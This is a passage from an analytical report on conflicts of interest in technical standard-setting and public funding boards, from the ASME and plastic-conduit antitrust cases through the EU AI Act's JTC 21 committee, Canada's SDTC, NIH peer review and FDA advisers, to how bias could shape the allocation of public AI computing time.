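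Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed the letter, which Hardin had helped to write. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as they did with all such letters, and the rules let him reply without consulting his subcommittee as long as he treated the reply as unofficial. An ASME employee then signed the reply and sent it out on ASME letterhead without checking it.

The reply said that a time delay would leave "no positive assurance" against a dangerous fall in the water level. This was poor engineering, because a probe placed high enough would allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. When Hydrolevel complained, ASME conceded that the code did not ban time delays, but its letter ended with a warning that James, by then the subcommittee's chairman, had suggested. ASME also investigated and cleared everyone, because it never discovered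 James's role in the original letter. His role came out in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel sued within months, and before the trial it sold all its assets except the lawsuit for salvage value.

The Supreme Court ruled six to three against ASME. It held that a standards body is liable under antitrust law when its officials use its apparent authority to harm a competitor, even if the body neither approved the act nor gained from it. Customers had believed the letter because it came from ASME. The majority also reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its committees were doing.

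Justice Powell, dissenting, thought the ruling unfair to ASME, a charity-like body that received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone. The trial court had ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million, though an appeals court had since found that sum excessive and sent it back for reconsideration. The two companies that benefited had settled for a combined $800,000. Powell feared that ASME would stop answering questions, but it began publishing its answers instead. In a few cases, the review before publication found technical errors.

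A footnote to the opinion quotes a 1973 memo in which a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James because of his skill in getting code-making bodies to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". He called this a planned strategy and credited it for a market share of more than 70 percent. He may have overstated its effect, since he wanted to keep James and the company had been strong for decades. But the memo does show that the company saw James's committee posts as a commercial asset.

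### A meeting about plastic pipes

The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt almost unchanged. In 1980, nearly all conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, was steel. Indian Head, which made plastic conduit, proposed adding it to the code's 1981 edition. One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, so it needed only a simple majority at the annual meeting.

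The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote no, according to the US Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel group had got round the rules but not broken them.

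A jury found that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules and had acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. There was some scientific basis for fearing toxic fumes from the conduit in high-rise fires. The jury still decided that the company had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade. It put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples.

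The trial judge threw out the verdict. American law protects companies that lobby government together, even for measures that would hurt their rivals, and he thought influencing a code that so many governments copied was much the same thing. The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. No government had given the association any official authority, and some of its voters stood to profit from keeping a competitor out. The Court said members could not excuse such conduct by arguing that the rules lacked safeguards against it. The justices decided only that Allied Tube had no immunity. They declined to review whether its conduct broke antitrust law, so the jury's finding on that stood.

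The association approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. The steel companies had delayed approval by three years for the low buildings and six for the rest. Unlike James, they had worked largely in the open. A rule requiring him to declare his part in the letter would probably have stopped him, but the steel companies' vote would have been the same even if everyone in the hall had known who employed the 230 recruits.

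### Votes, alliances and patents in mobile telephony

Some standards bodies give large companies more votes by design. Companies can join the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) directly, and in a weighted vote each member's share depends on its turnover from electronic communications, which also sets its fee. The smallest members get one vote and the largest get 45. A proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast, so members with 30 percent can block it. Committees prefer consensus and seldom vote, but members can work out how a vote would go, and that affects how long a small firm will keep objecting.

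ETSI's weighted voting has a reasonable basis, since large manufacturers and network operators have to build the standards ETSI agrees. The weighting is harder to defend when a standard supports a law. In 2022 the EU required that only delegates of national standards bodies take the main decisions on standards the Commission requests.

ETSI is also a partner in 3GPP, the international project that writes the specifications for mobile networks. In *Competing Through Cooperation*, Aija Leiponen (2008) followed companies in 3GPP over time and found that those which also took part in outside industry consortia were better able to influence new specifications. In a consortium, engineers from several firms can agree on a technical position before the formal meeting, so a firm that attends only the official meetings may find the question already settled. Good engineers may both attract allies and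 win arguments, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the alliances from the quality of the proposals.

A patent is extremely valuable if a standard requires it, because every maker that follows the standard needs a licence. *Just-in-Time Patents and the Development of Standards* (Kang and Bekkers, 2015) compared the dates of patent applications with the dates and attendance lists of 3GPP meetings. Companies often applied for a patent just before a meeting and then sent its inventor to argue for including the technology. These patents had less technical merit than others in the same standards. This is stronger evidence of steering than a count of delegates, because the low merit makes it harder to argue that the best technology won.

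Company involvement can also slow a committee down. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe studied the Internet Engineering Task Force, which took much longer to finish its standards in 2003 than in 1993. He used the e-mail addresses on working groups' mailing lists to measure how commercial each group was, and compared documents meant to become standards with documents that were only for information. Commercial participation was associated with extra delay in the documents meant to become standards, where companies had something to win or lose. If the work had simply become more difficult, both kinds should have slowed alike. Delay harms the public even when the final text is fair, though Simcoe's evidence does not show whether the texts got better or worse.

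### Who writes the standards for the EU's AI Act?

The EU's AI Act sets fairly general requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. It requires risk management, for instance, but doesn't specify in detail what that involves. The European Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to fill in the detail by writing *harmonised standards*. The law presumes that a company following one of these standards meets the requirements that the standard covers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards are part of EU law.

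CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee called JTC 21. They do not publish a list of its members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part or whom those people work for. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) got round this by searching LinkedIn and other websites. The group, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found 143 people who appeared to belong to the committee:

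| Represented | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies made up 55 percent of the committee members that Corporate Europe Observatory identified. But the Commission put the full membership at more than 200, so the search missed at least 57 people. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the true share could be anywhere from 39 to 68 percent, depending on who the missing people were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who advertises their membership, which is doubtful because consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a good reason to mention theirs on LinkedIn.

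The count is better evidence of a strong industry presence than of domination by a few American firms. More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, worked for American corporations, and roughly as many people came from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Huawei each had four current employees in the count.

The case that large firms dominate rests more on Corporate Europe Observatory's interviews, many of them anonymous. A multinational can join the national delegations of several countries where it has offices, and national bodies vote on drafts. One expert described hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then realising that "they all have the same line manager". This is a milder form of what happened in the vote on plastic conduit, and it is harder to spot because speakers give only their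 name and country. Consultants, much like the lawyers in ICANN's working groups, do not have to say who pays them.

National committees can also have fewer active members than listed ones. An officer in one committee said about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, though a head of delegation must present the position the national committee has agreed on. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry. The British committee had two civil-society members out of 89.

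### What the Commission and the Ombudsman said

In January 2025 the European Commission accepted that industry still held a majority on JTC 21, but called this a normal feature of technical standards and said that civil society was better represented there than in other safety fields. Its account had changed a year later, when it replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a survey, launched in March 2025 by a group within JTC 21, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

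The two counts may not conflict as much as they seem. A self-employed consultant might be counted as an independent in the survey and as a consultancy in Corporate Europe Observatory's table. The survey's results are on a platform that requires a login, and the Commission's reply didn't say how many members had answered. A trade-union representative chaired the group that ran the survey, so industry at least did not lead it. Both counts give a delegate who attends once a year the same weight as one who drafts the text.

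Better figures would be easy to collect by asking members who employs them. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The officials who must approve the standards therefore cannot look up which companies the drafters work for.

Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the Commission to apply its expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission refused because this would shut out every company that makes AI systems. That is a good reason not to exclude people with conflicts, but a much weaker reason not to name their employers. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards.

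The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026), but she asked the Commission to improve transparency. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the request two days later. The Commission had already proposed reforms in October that would speed up standard-setting and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These two aims may conflict if Simcoe is right about why committees slow down.

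### A standard that the large firms did not get

The best test of influence is whether companies got the text they wanted. On quality management (the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products up to standard), they largely did not. An international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, already covered AI management. The Microsoft employee who had edited it was also JTC 21's editor for the European version. According to an expert interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory, American technology companies pushed hard for the EU to adopt the international text. This would have suited firms that already followed it.

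Other members objected that ISO/IEC 42001 dealt with a company's organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with products. They also objected that it considered risks to the organisation, not to people's health, safety or rights. The committee agreed to review the text line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission separately judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. The EU has since published the reference to a separate European standard, EN 18286, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes as the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI.

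It probably helped that Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association for small firms, chairs the working group responsible for quality management, and that the Commission could refuse the result, which gave the objectors a reason to hold out. The Commission had used the consultancy EY to assess drafts of earlier standards. EY also took part in JTC 21, and when Corporate Europe Observatory asked about a possible conflict of interest, the Commission confirmed that EY would not assess the AI standards. It told the Ombudsman that its own staff had the expertise to do so. Even so, the international text was the starting point, and the firms that preferred it could still follow it elsewhere.

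### Paid seats at the Agentic AI Foundation

Companies can also set up a new body and pay for seats on its board. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to look after shared tools for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to outside data and programs. OpenAI contributed a format for instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose.

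Members in the most expensive tier get a seat on the governing board. The eight founding members in that tier were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of them have also contributed to the NAIRR pilot.

The foundation's board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, while each project's maintainers make its technical decisions. Paying for a board seat therefore does not let a company directly change the Model Context Protocol. But the board can decide whether a rival protocol gets the foundation's money and name. The board's and maintainers' roles are also not fully separate, since Anthropic's staff created the protocol and have led its maintenance. Nobody has shown that a board member has misused a seat, and outsiders can at least see which companies paid for one, which they cannot see on JTC 21.

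### Why standards bodies want company people

The companies have a serious defence in that their engineers are among the few people who know what a product can do and what a change would cost. A standard is also useless if manufacturers reject it. If a committee of professors wrote an excellent charger standard that no car maker followed, drivers would still need adapters.

Engineers' societies defend their committees on these grounds, but with conditions. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) argues that serving on a committee is ethical and valuable when the committee has an equal balance of interests and its members fully disclose their own and act in good faith. Many American committees work under a rule that no interest group may dominate. Hardin and James plainly failed the society's conditions, as did the steel companies. JTC 21 cannot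 show that it meets them, because its members do not have to disclose whom they represent.

Only part of this defence applies to a public computing pool. The pool does need engineers who know which programs run well on which machines. But while a standard only works if companies agree to use it, a laboratory can use its 50,000 GPU-hours whether or not any company on the board thinks it should have them.

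## How large is the bias when interested people hand out public money?

Economists have found clear bias when people with a stake judge applications for public money, but the best estimate, based on scientists judging one another's work, is small, at a few percent of an applicant's chances. The evidence on company directors who award money within their own industry is much rougher. The best-documented case is a Canadian fund for clean technology, whose records show dozens of broken rules but not how many awards would otherwise have gone to someone else.

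### A board drawn from the industry it funded

Parliament created Sustainable Development Technology Canada (SDTC), a non-profit, in 2001 to fund new technologies for the climate, air, water and soil. All its money came from the federal government, which committed a total of 2.1 billion Canadian dollars but left SDTC to choose the projects. The founding act required a board that represented business and developers of such technologies, so conflicts of interest were certain to arise.

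The federal cabinet appointed seven of the 15 directors, including the chair. A separate council of members, meant to represent people, businesses and non-profits in the field, appointed the other eight. The act required the council to have 15 members. It had 14 in March 2017, but it then left vacancies unfilled with the board's support, and by 2020 it had two members, one of whom was SDTC's outside lawyer. These two people appointed five directors, although the council's quorum was five. A committee of the board recommended the candidates, so sitting directors were in effect proposing new colleagues to two people.

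SDTC's staff assessed each application, usually with two outside experts, and either rejected it or sent it to a project review committee of directors. The committee made a recommendation and the full board voted. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Sustainable Development Technology Canada* (2024) covers March 2017 to December 2023, when 532 applicants submitted full proposals. Staff rejected 284 and the board rejected 22. The board approved the other 226, worth $836 million. The board therefore rejected only about one in eleven of the proposals that reached it, and its votes would not show any favouritism in the earlier stages.

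The auditors went through the minutes of every meeting of the board and its review committee. Directors had declared a conflict and stayed out of the vote 96 times. In 90 other cases, directors or outside experts had not followed SDTC's conflict-of-interest policies:

| Type of funding | Cases | Funding approved (Canadian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed (small grants to very young firms) | 12 | $1.2 million |
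| Ecosystem (partnerships and networks) | 1 | $5.0 million |
| Start-up | 10 | $24.8 million |
| Scale-up | 4 | $33.0 million |
| Pandemic relief | 63 | $11.9 million |
| Total | 90 | $75.9 million |

Some of these cases may be errors in the minutes. In 25 of them, directors appeared to have voted on projects for which they had already declared a conflict. For about half of those 25, the directors told the auditors that they had left the vote or had no conflict. But they had approved the minutes without correcting them, and SDTC kept no other record. It did not create a register of directors' conflicts until 2022.

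The rules were also looser for directors than for staff. Employees could not invest in a company that SDTC was funding until five years after the project ended. Directors only had to avoid trading a company's shares while its application was under way and for three business days after the announcement. The auditors found directors with investments in seven funded companies, and one director who had earned consulting fees from a company while SDTC was still paying for its project.

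None of this shows how many awards were wrong. Two of the projects behind the 90 cases, worth $12 million, did not qualify for funding. Without the Seed grants and pandemic payments, there were 15 cases involving at most 15 projects, so at least 13 percent of those projects were ineligible. The auditors found four ineligible projects, or about 10 percent, in a representative sample of 42 from the whole portfolio. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. Checking eligibility also misses cases where an eligible project took the place of a better one. The auditors concluded that nobody could determine whether the results would have been different if the directors had not taken part.

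### Did the pandemic payments go to everyone?

The 63 pandemic cases came from two votes, in March 2020 and March 2021, which gave existing grant-holders a total of $38.5 million in relief. The Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner's *Verschuren Report* describes who received it. In 2020, the board gave every company with an active project an extra 5 percent of its original grant, with a minimum of $15,000 so that the smallest would get a useful sum, and 118 projects received payments. In 2021, Scale-up companies that already had revenue and customers could get up to 10 percent, other eligible companies up to 5 percent, and holders of Seed grants nothing. Staff decided which companies met the criteria, and 102 projects received money.

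The first payment went to all the firms SDTC was then funding, but the second did not. This considerably weakens the charge of favouritism, especially for 2020. A director who votes the same percentage to 118 companies cannot favour her own over the other 117. In about a third of the 63 cases, the conflict may also have ended before the vote, as the directors said it had.

A flat rate can still favour a group. Firms already in the scheme got $38.5 million without any analysis of what each one needed, and firms outside it got none. A board with fewer investments in the existing portfolio might have kept some of that money for new applicants. Stigler's theory would predict the board's choice, but concern for young companies in the first weeks of the pandemic would explain it just as well.

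Excluding the pandemic payments removes 70 percent of the cases but only 16 percent of the money, so it also helps SDTC's directors less than it might seem to. The other 27 cases cover $64 million.

The directors had a lawyer's opinion that they could all vote, because they had declared their conflicts earlier and the proposal treated every company alike. Canada's conflict-of-interest law exempts decisions that affect an official only as one of a "broad class of persons". The commissioner considered his provincial counterparts' rulings that 20,000 members of farm organisations in Ontario were a broad class but 34 electricity retailers in Alberta were not. He ruled that the companies SDTC had funded were not a broad class either.

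The opinion was wrong, but it addressed a real difficulty. If everyone with a declared conflict had left the room, few people might have remained to decide. Thirteen directors attended the first meeting and 14 the second, so the 63 cases averaged more than two per director at each vote.

### The chair, the small shareholder and the end of SDTC

The commissioner investigated two directors. Annette Verschuren, the chair from 2019, had founded the energy-storage company NRStor and was its chief executive and majority owner. She proposed both motions on pandemic relief, which brought NRStor $217,661. The commissioner found that she broke the law by taking part, and that she also broke it in votes on Seed grants for companies nominated by two business accelerators whose boards she sat on. She abstained in most of those votes but stayed in the room.

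He cleared her of trying to influence her colleagues. The relief payments had not been her idea, and she had no part in setting the criteria. She had declared her interest in NRStor before her appointment, and she left the room 14 times when the board discussed larger grants in which she had a conflict.

Guy Ouimet voted for the same two payments. He had an option on up to 1 percent of the founders' shares in Lithion, a battery-recycling company, and he used it between the two votes. The member of Parliament who complained about him said Lithion had received almost $400,000 in relief, so Ouimet's share would have been worth at most about $4,000. The Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner's *Ouimet Report* dismissed the allegations because the stake was too small to create a risk.

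The auditors measured compliance with SDTC's own policy, which covered even the appearance of a conflict, and they counted a vote by a majority owner the same as a vote by someone with a trivial stake. The 90 cases are good evidence that SDTC managed its conflicts badly, but they give little indication of how much each conflict influenced a vote.

Government oversight did not catch the problem early. A senior official from the industry department regularly attended board meetings, but nobody had defined his role, and the directors took his presence to mean that the department agreed with their decisions. In June 2024, the industry minister promised closer supervision and said the National Research Council, a federal research agency, would take over SDTC's work (Government of Canada, *Minister Champagne announces a new governance framework for cleantech funding*, 2024). In the meantime, the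 government appointed a new chair and two new directors, all former senior public servants, The Logic reported. By March 2025, the council had taken over 167 funding agreements (Lowey, *Trouble-plagued Sustainable Development Technology Corporation is now officially history*, 2026).

### Nine-tenths of the money

California's stem cell agency had a similar design and, at first glance, a much more alarming result. Voters created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine in 2004 with $3 billion of state borrowing. The law reserved many of the 29 board seats for leaders of universities and research institutes, the places most likely to apply for grants. Other seats went to patient advocates and people from life-science companies. Scientists from outside California scored the applications, and the board made the awards. Members did not vote on applications from their own institutions.

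The journalist David Jensen, who followed the agency for years, calculated that about 90 percent of its money had gone to institutions with ties to board members. This figure doesn't prove bias, because those institutions, which included Stanford and the University of California's medical campuses, employed most of the state's stem cell scientists. A panel with no ties to the institutions would also have given them most of the money.

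Judging whether the board favoured its own institutions would require comparing them with similar applicants that had no seat. Suppose a pool receives 50 applications from universities on its board and 150 from others, and funds 60 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. If large universities without a seat also succeed 60 percent of the time, the seats made no visible difference. Equal success rates don't prove fairness either. If both groups succeed 30 percent of the time but the universities on the board sent weaker proposals, the board has favoured them.

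A few incidents in California are more telling than the overall share. In 2007, a board member who ran a research institute wrote to the agency's staff urging them to reverse a decision against one of its scientists, and the state's ethics regulator later gave him a warning. In 2012, after the agency's former chair had spoken for the company StemCells Inc., the board narrowly approved about $20 million for it, although the scientific reviewers had twice declined to recommend the project. A record of the cases in which a board overruled its reviewers would show whom those decisions helped. Overruling reviewers isn't always wrong, and patient advocates may value a risky project more than scientists do.

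The Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academies, reviewed the agency in 2012 and recommended a board with a majority of independent members. It based this recommendation on the members' competing interests, not on evidence that any award was wrong. Early in 2013, the board decided that the 13 members from institutions eligible for grants would stop voting on awards, though they could still join the discussion. It kept their seats because the law had created them. In 2020, voters gave the agency another $5.5 billion and enlarged the board to 35.

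### Reviewers who favour their own field, and know it better

A reviewer who knows an applicant's field may favour it, but may also be better at telling good work from bad. Li (2013) measured both effects in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, a study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its committees of working scientists reject more than 80 percent of applicants.

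In Li's model, a committee can fund an application or spend the money elsewhere, which has value U. A reviewer from the applicant's field judges the quality of the work more accurately than an outsider, but he gets a private benefit, B, if the application wins. He recommends work outside his field when he expects its quality to be above U, and work in his own field when he expects it to be above U − B. If U is 70 points and B is 5, he will recommend a project in his own field that he expects to score 66, and the committee will lose four points on average by taking his advice. But he is less likely than an outsider to mistake a 50 for an 80. If B is too large, the committee can learn nothing from his recommendation and does better to ignore it.

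A reviewer's expertise helps strong applicants and hurts weak ones, because the reviewer can tell them apart, whereas a bias towards the reviewer's own field helps both. To separate the two effects, Li needed to know the quality of every application, including the ones that failed. NIH applicants often propose work that they have nearly finished, and they tend to publish it even if they get no grant. She therefore matched the titles of almost 100,000 applications to the applicants' later articles and counted the citations, using only articles that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them.

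Li treated a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused relatedness with merit. To avoid this, Li used the difference between the committees' permanent members, who serve for four years, and their temporary members. The two groups have similar qualifications, but the permanent members have more influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. The method requires such applicants to be of similar quality, which the online appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* checks.

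Each additional permanent committee member related to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, for example from 20 percent to about 20.6 percent. That is a small change, though Li calculated that a proposal would have to be a quarter of a standard deviation better to get the same benefit. Related reviewers were also better judges. The correlation Li used to measure how well committees identified good work was more than 50 percent higher for applicants with at least one permanent member from their field.

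Li then estimated that if the committees treated related applicants as unrelated, removing both the bias and the extra knowledge, the quality of NIH-funded research would fall by two to three percent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives a figure of around 3 percent, from the published version of Li's paper. Li (2017) cautiously concludes in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

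This is the strongest evidence that excluding interested people can make decisions worse, but it covers only one kind of interest. The reviewers Li studied liked work that resembled their own. NIH already keeps reviewers away from applications by their own institutions and close collaborators, so Li measured the bias that remained after those more obvious conflicts were removed. A director who owns a tenth of an applicant company has a much larger bias than a biologist who likes other people's work on the protein she studies, and owning shares doesn't help the director judge the science.

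Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality, since scientists in a popular field cite one another more. And a small average effect can matter a good deal to the people it hurts. Li worries that students from minority groups or rural colleges may avoid a field that looks like a private club. A study of applicants would not measure that loss.

Experts do not always favour their own field. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a large research university and randomly assigned proposals to reviewers, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Krisch, in *Tough Crowd*, reports a 2016 study of peer review that also found that the people who knew the subject best were the harshest critics.

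These findings seem to conflict with Li's. Specialists may notice more flaws but still want their own field to win. Reviewers in the university's experiment scored proposals separately, so nobody could argue for a colleague in front of the others, whereas Li's permanent members met with the rest of the committee and could persuade them. The two measures may also capture different things. A reviewer who has cited somebody already thinks the work worth citing, which isn't true of everyone in the same specialty.

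### Advisers with ties to drug companies

Li could not see how individual reviewers voted, because NIH destroys those records after each meeting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, publishes its advisers' votes by name, so researchers can see whether people with a financial stake vote differently from colleagues who have heard the same evidence. However, FDA advisory committees don't ration anything, so they are less like a computing pool than NIH is.

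In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial interest was in the company that made the drug had 49 percent higher odds of voting in its favour than members with no ties. If 60 percent of members with no ties voted yes, about 69 percent of members with that interest would do so. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had almost five times the odds of members with no ties, so about 88 percent of them would vote yes on the same assumption.

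Members with ties to both the company and its competitors were not detectably more favourable than members with no ties. They may have had less to gain from any one company's success, or their wider experience may have made them harder to impress. An engineer who has consulted for five chip makers may therefore be less biased than one who works for a single firm, even though the consultant may have more interests to declare.

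The money may not have caused the yes votes, because companies invite doctors who already like their products onto their advisory boards. Pham-Kanter also could not establish which members were right about the drugs. A member who had worked closely with the company might have known something useful about the drug that the others didn't. To check who was right, researchers would need to follow the drugs after the votes, much as Li followed the applicants' articles.

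The advisers' votes carry weight. From 2010 to 2021, the FDA acted in line with them in a majority of cases, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. When the FDA and its advisers disagreed, the FDA was more likely to favour approval.

Many of the members who represent patients and consumers also have links to industry. Kanter (who previously published as Pham-Kanter) and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11 percent, the company whose drug was under review was one of the donors. Often nobody disclosed the link at the meeting.

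Kanter and Mankowitz measured ties but not votes, so they don't know whether the representatives favoured the donors. Their figures are probably too low, because they assumed that groups without a published donor list had no drug-company donors. The public-interest advocates on CalCompute's planning body could have similar ties to technology companies.

### Bankers on the boards of the Federal Reserve Banks

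The closest American parallel to a company with a seat on a public computing board may be a bank with a seat at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Each of the Federal Reserve's 12 regional Reserve Banks has nine directors. Banks in the region elect six of them, three of them to represent the banks. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve lent very large sums to banks while bankers sat on these boards.

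The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, reported in 2011 that at least 18 current and former directors had ties to institutions that used the emergency lending programmes. This is the same kind of evidence as the 90 percent in California. The programmes were for large financial institutions, and banks elect executives of such institutions to these boards. The directors did not take part in the loan decisions.

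In *The Politics of Government Investment* (2012), Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura studied a separate rescue programme, in which the US Treasury invested about $205 billion in banks. They collected information on which banks had applied, so they could compare successful applicants with unsuccessful ones. They found that politically connected banks were more likely to receive money, even after allowing for differences such as size and financial health. In an early version, they estimated that a bank with an executive on a Reserve Bank's board was 31 percent more likely to receive it.

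Duchin and Sosyura found that the officials' investments in connected banks did worse than the others. This suggests that the officials had set a lower bar for those banks. If they had instead known something good about the banks that the accounts did not show, these investments should have done at least as well as the others. Li's results point the other way, since the related reviewers at NIH did pick out better work.

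Recipients' later results are a powerful test of favouritism, but they can mislead. Averages include many applicants who would have won under any rules, so strong connected firms can hide a few weak ones that were funded as a favour. Poor returns can also suggest favouritism where there was none, because the Treasury wanted to keep credit flowing as well as earn a return and may have had good reasons to support a bank with poor prospects. The study combined board seats with lobbying, campaign donations and links to politicians, so the poor returns it found are weak evidence about Reserve Bank seats alone.

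Congress responded to the crisis in 2010 by barring the three directors who represent the banks on each Reserve Bank's board from voting on its president. This addresses their power over the Reserve Bank, but it would have made no difference to the Treasury's rescue programme, because the boards did not decide which banks received that money. Any advantage from a seat must have come some other way, such as through familiarity with the regulators who handled the applications.

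## What would bias look like in the sharing out of computing time?

A director could usually help a connected applicant just as much without voting for it, by influencing which chips the pool buys, how many points a project earns for being ready to start, or which machine it gets after approval. Each looks like an ordinary technical decision. No public evidence shows that a company's stake has changed who got time in a computing pool, but companies already make or influence several of these decisions.

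### How computing time differs from names and standards

Computing time is rival, like internet addresses, but an unused address keeps its value while an unused hour of computing time is lost. If the 2,000 GPUs in the invented pool stood idle for a week, the public would lose 336,000 GPU-hours, nearly seven times what the team with the 200 training runs wanted on Anvil. This is why Michael and Middelkoop tell applicants to the NAIRR pilot to apply only when they can use the machines immediately. An honest board therefore has a good reason to prefer teams that can start quickly, but a biased board could use the same reason to justify its choices.

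Mistakes are also hard to reverse. AFRINIC could at least try to take back IP addresses that it thought a company was misusing. Once the wrong project has used 50,000 GPU-hours, a computing pool can only compensate the project that should have received them with later hours on older machines.

Two projects can receive 50,000 GPU-hours each, and one can get twice as much work done because its chips are newer. The team that asked for Anvil had measured its training runs as roughly twice as fast on H100 GPUs as on the older A100s. The pilot's January 2026 list of machines, which Dahan and colleagues presented, still included 472 V100s, which are older than either. Anyone who compared only the hours would think the pool had treated the two projects equally.

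Finally, users cannot copy a shared cluster and leave. A manufacturer that dislikes a standard still has the text and, with enough allies, can publish an amended version. A laboratory can take only its results, and if it has been working on a commercial cloud, even moving its data may be expensive. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (Sochat and Milroy, 2025) cites an estimate that clouds charge 3.5 to 80 times what outgoing data traffic costs them. The estimate comes from Cloudflare, which competes with the large clouds, so the upper figure deserves some suspicion.

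### Choosing the machines

The US national laboratories offer the clearest recent example of suppliers helping to choose hardware. In 2025 the Department of Energy announced two supercomputers with AMD chips for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. According to ExecutiveGov, the department presented the first, Lux, as a new kind of partnership and the second, Discovery, as the outcome of a competitive process. Both belong to a $1 billion deal, and Lux entered the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers in 14th place in November 2026 (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*).

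The department has made similar arrangements with Nvidia and Oracle. Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* describes a model of "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry", which implies that the companies will use some of the time themselves. The American Institute of Physics reported in its policy news that the announcements of nine such machines omitted how much the private partners would pay. Without that figure, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies paid a fair price for their share. IBM's and MCI's contributions to the NSFNET backbone raised the same problem.

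The laboratories may have chosen the right chips, but their choice still affects who can easily use a machine, because researchers write and tune their software for particular hardware. CIO Dive summarised a Stanford study of the products that large technology companies sell to governments and firms wanting more control over their AI. The study found that customers who adopted Nvidia's version would face high costs if they later switched to AMD or Intel. A laboratory whose programs already run on the chosen chips therefore starts with an advantage, even if no director intervenes on its behalf.

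### Who may apply

The NAIRR Pilot accepts applications from a wide range of American institutions, including start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. But according to its FAQ, individual resources may have their own eligibility rules, and these limit the resources a project can use. A donor can therefore narrow the pool of projects eligible for its credits without a vote.

So far there is little sign that donors hide such rules. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI or computing, including the NAIRR pilot and several run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Lavinda expected many unstated requirements but found three across all ten. Nine programmes stated who could apply, and five excluded some types of institution. Nobody has documented a company writing a computing pool's eligibility rule to suit a connected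 applicant.

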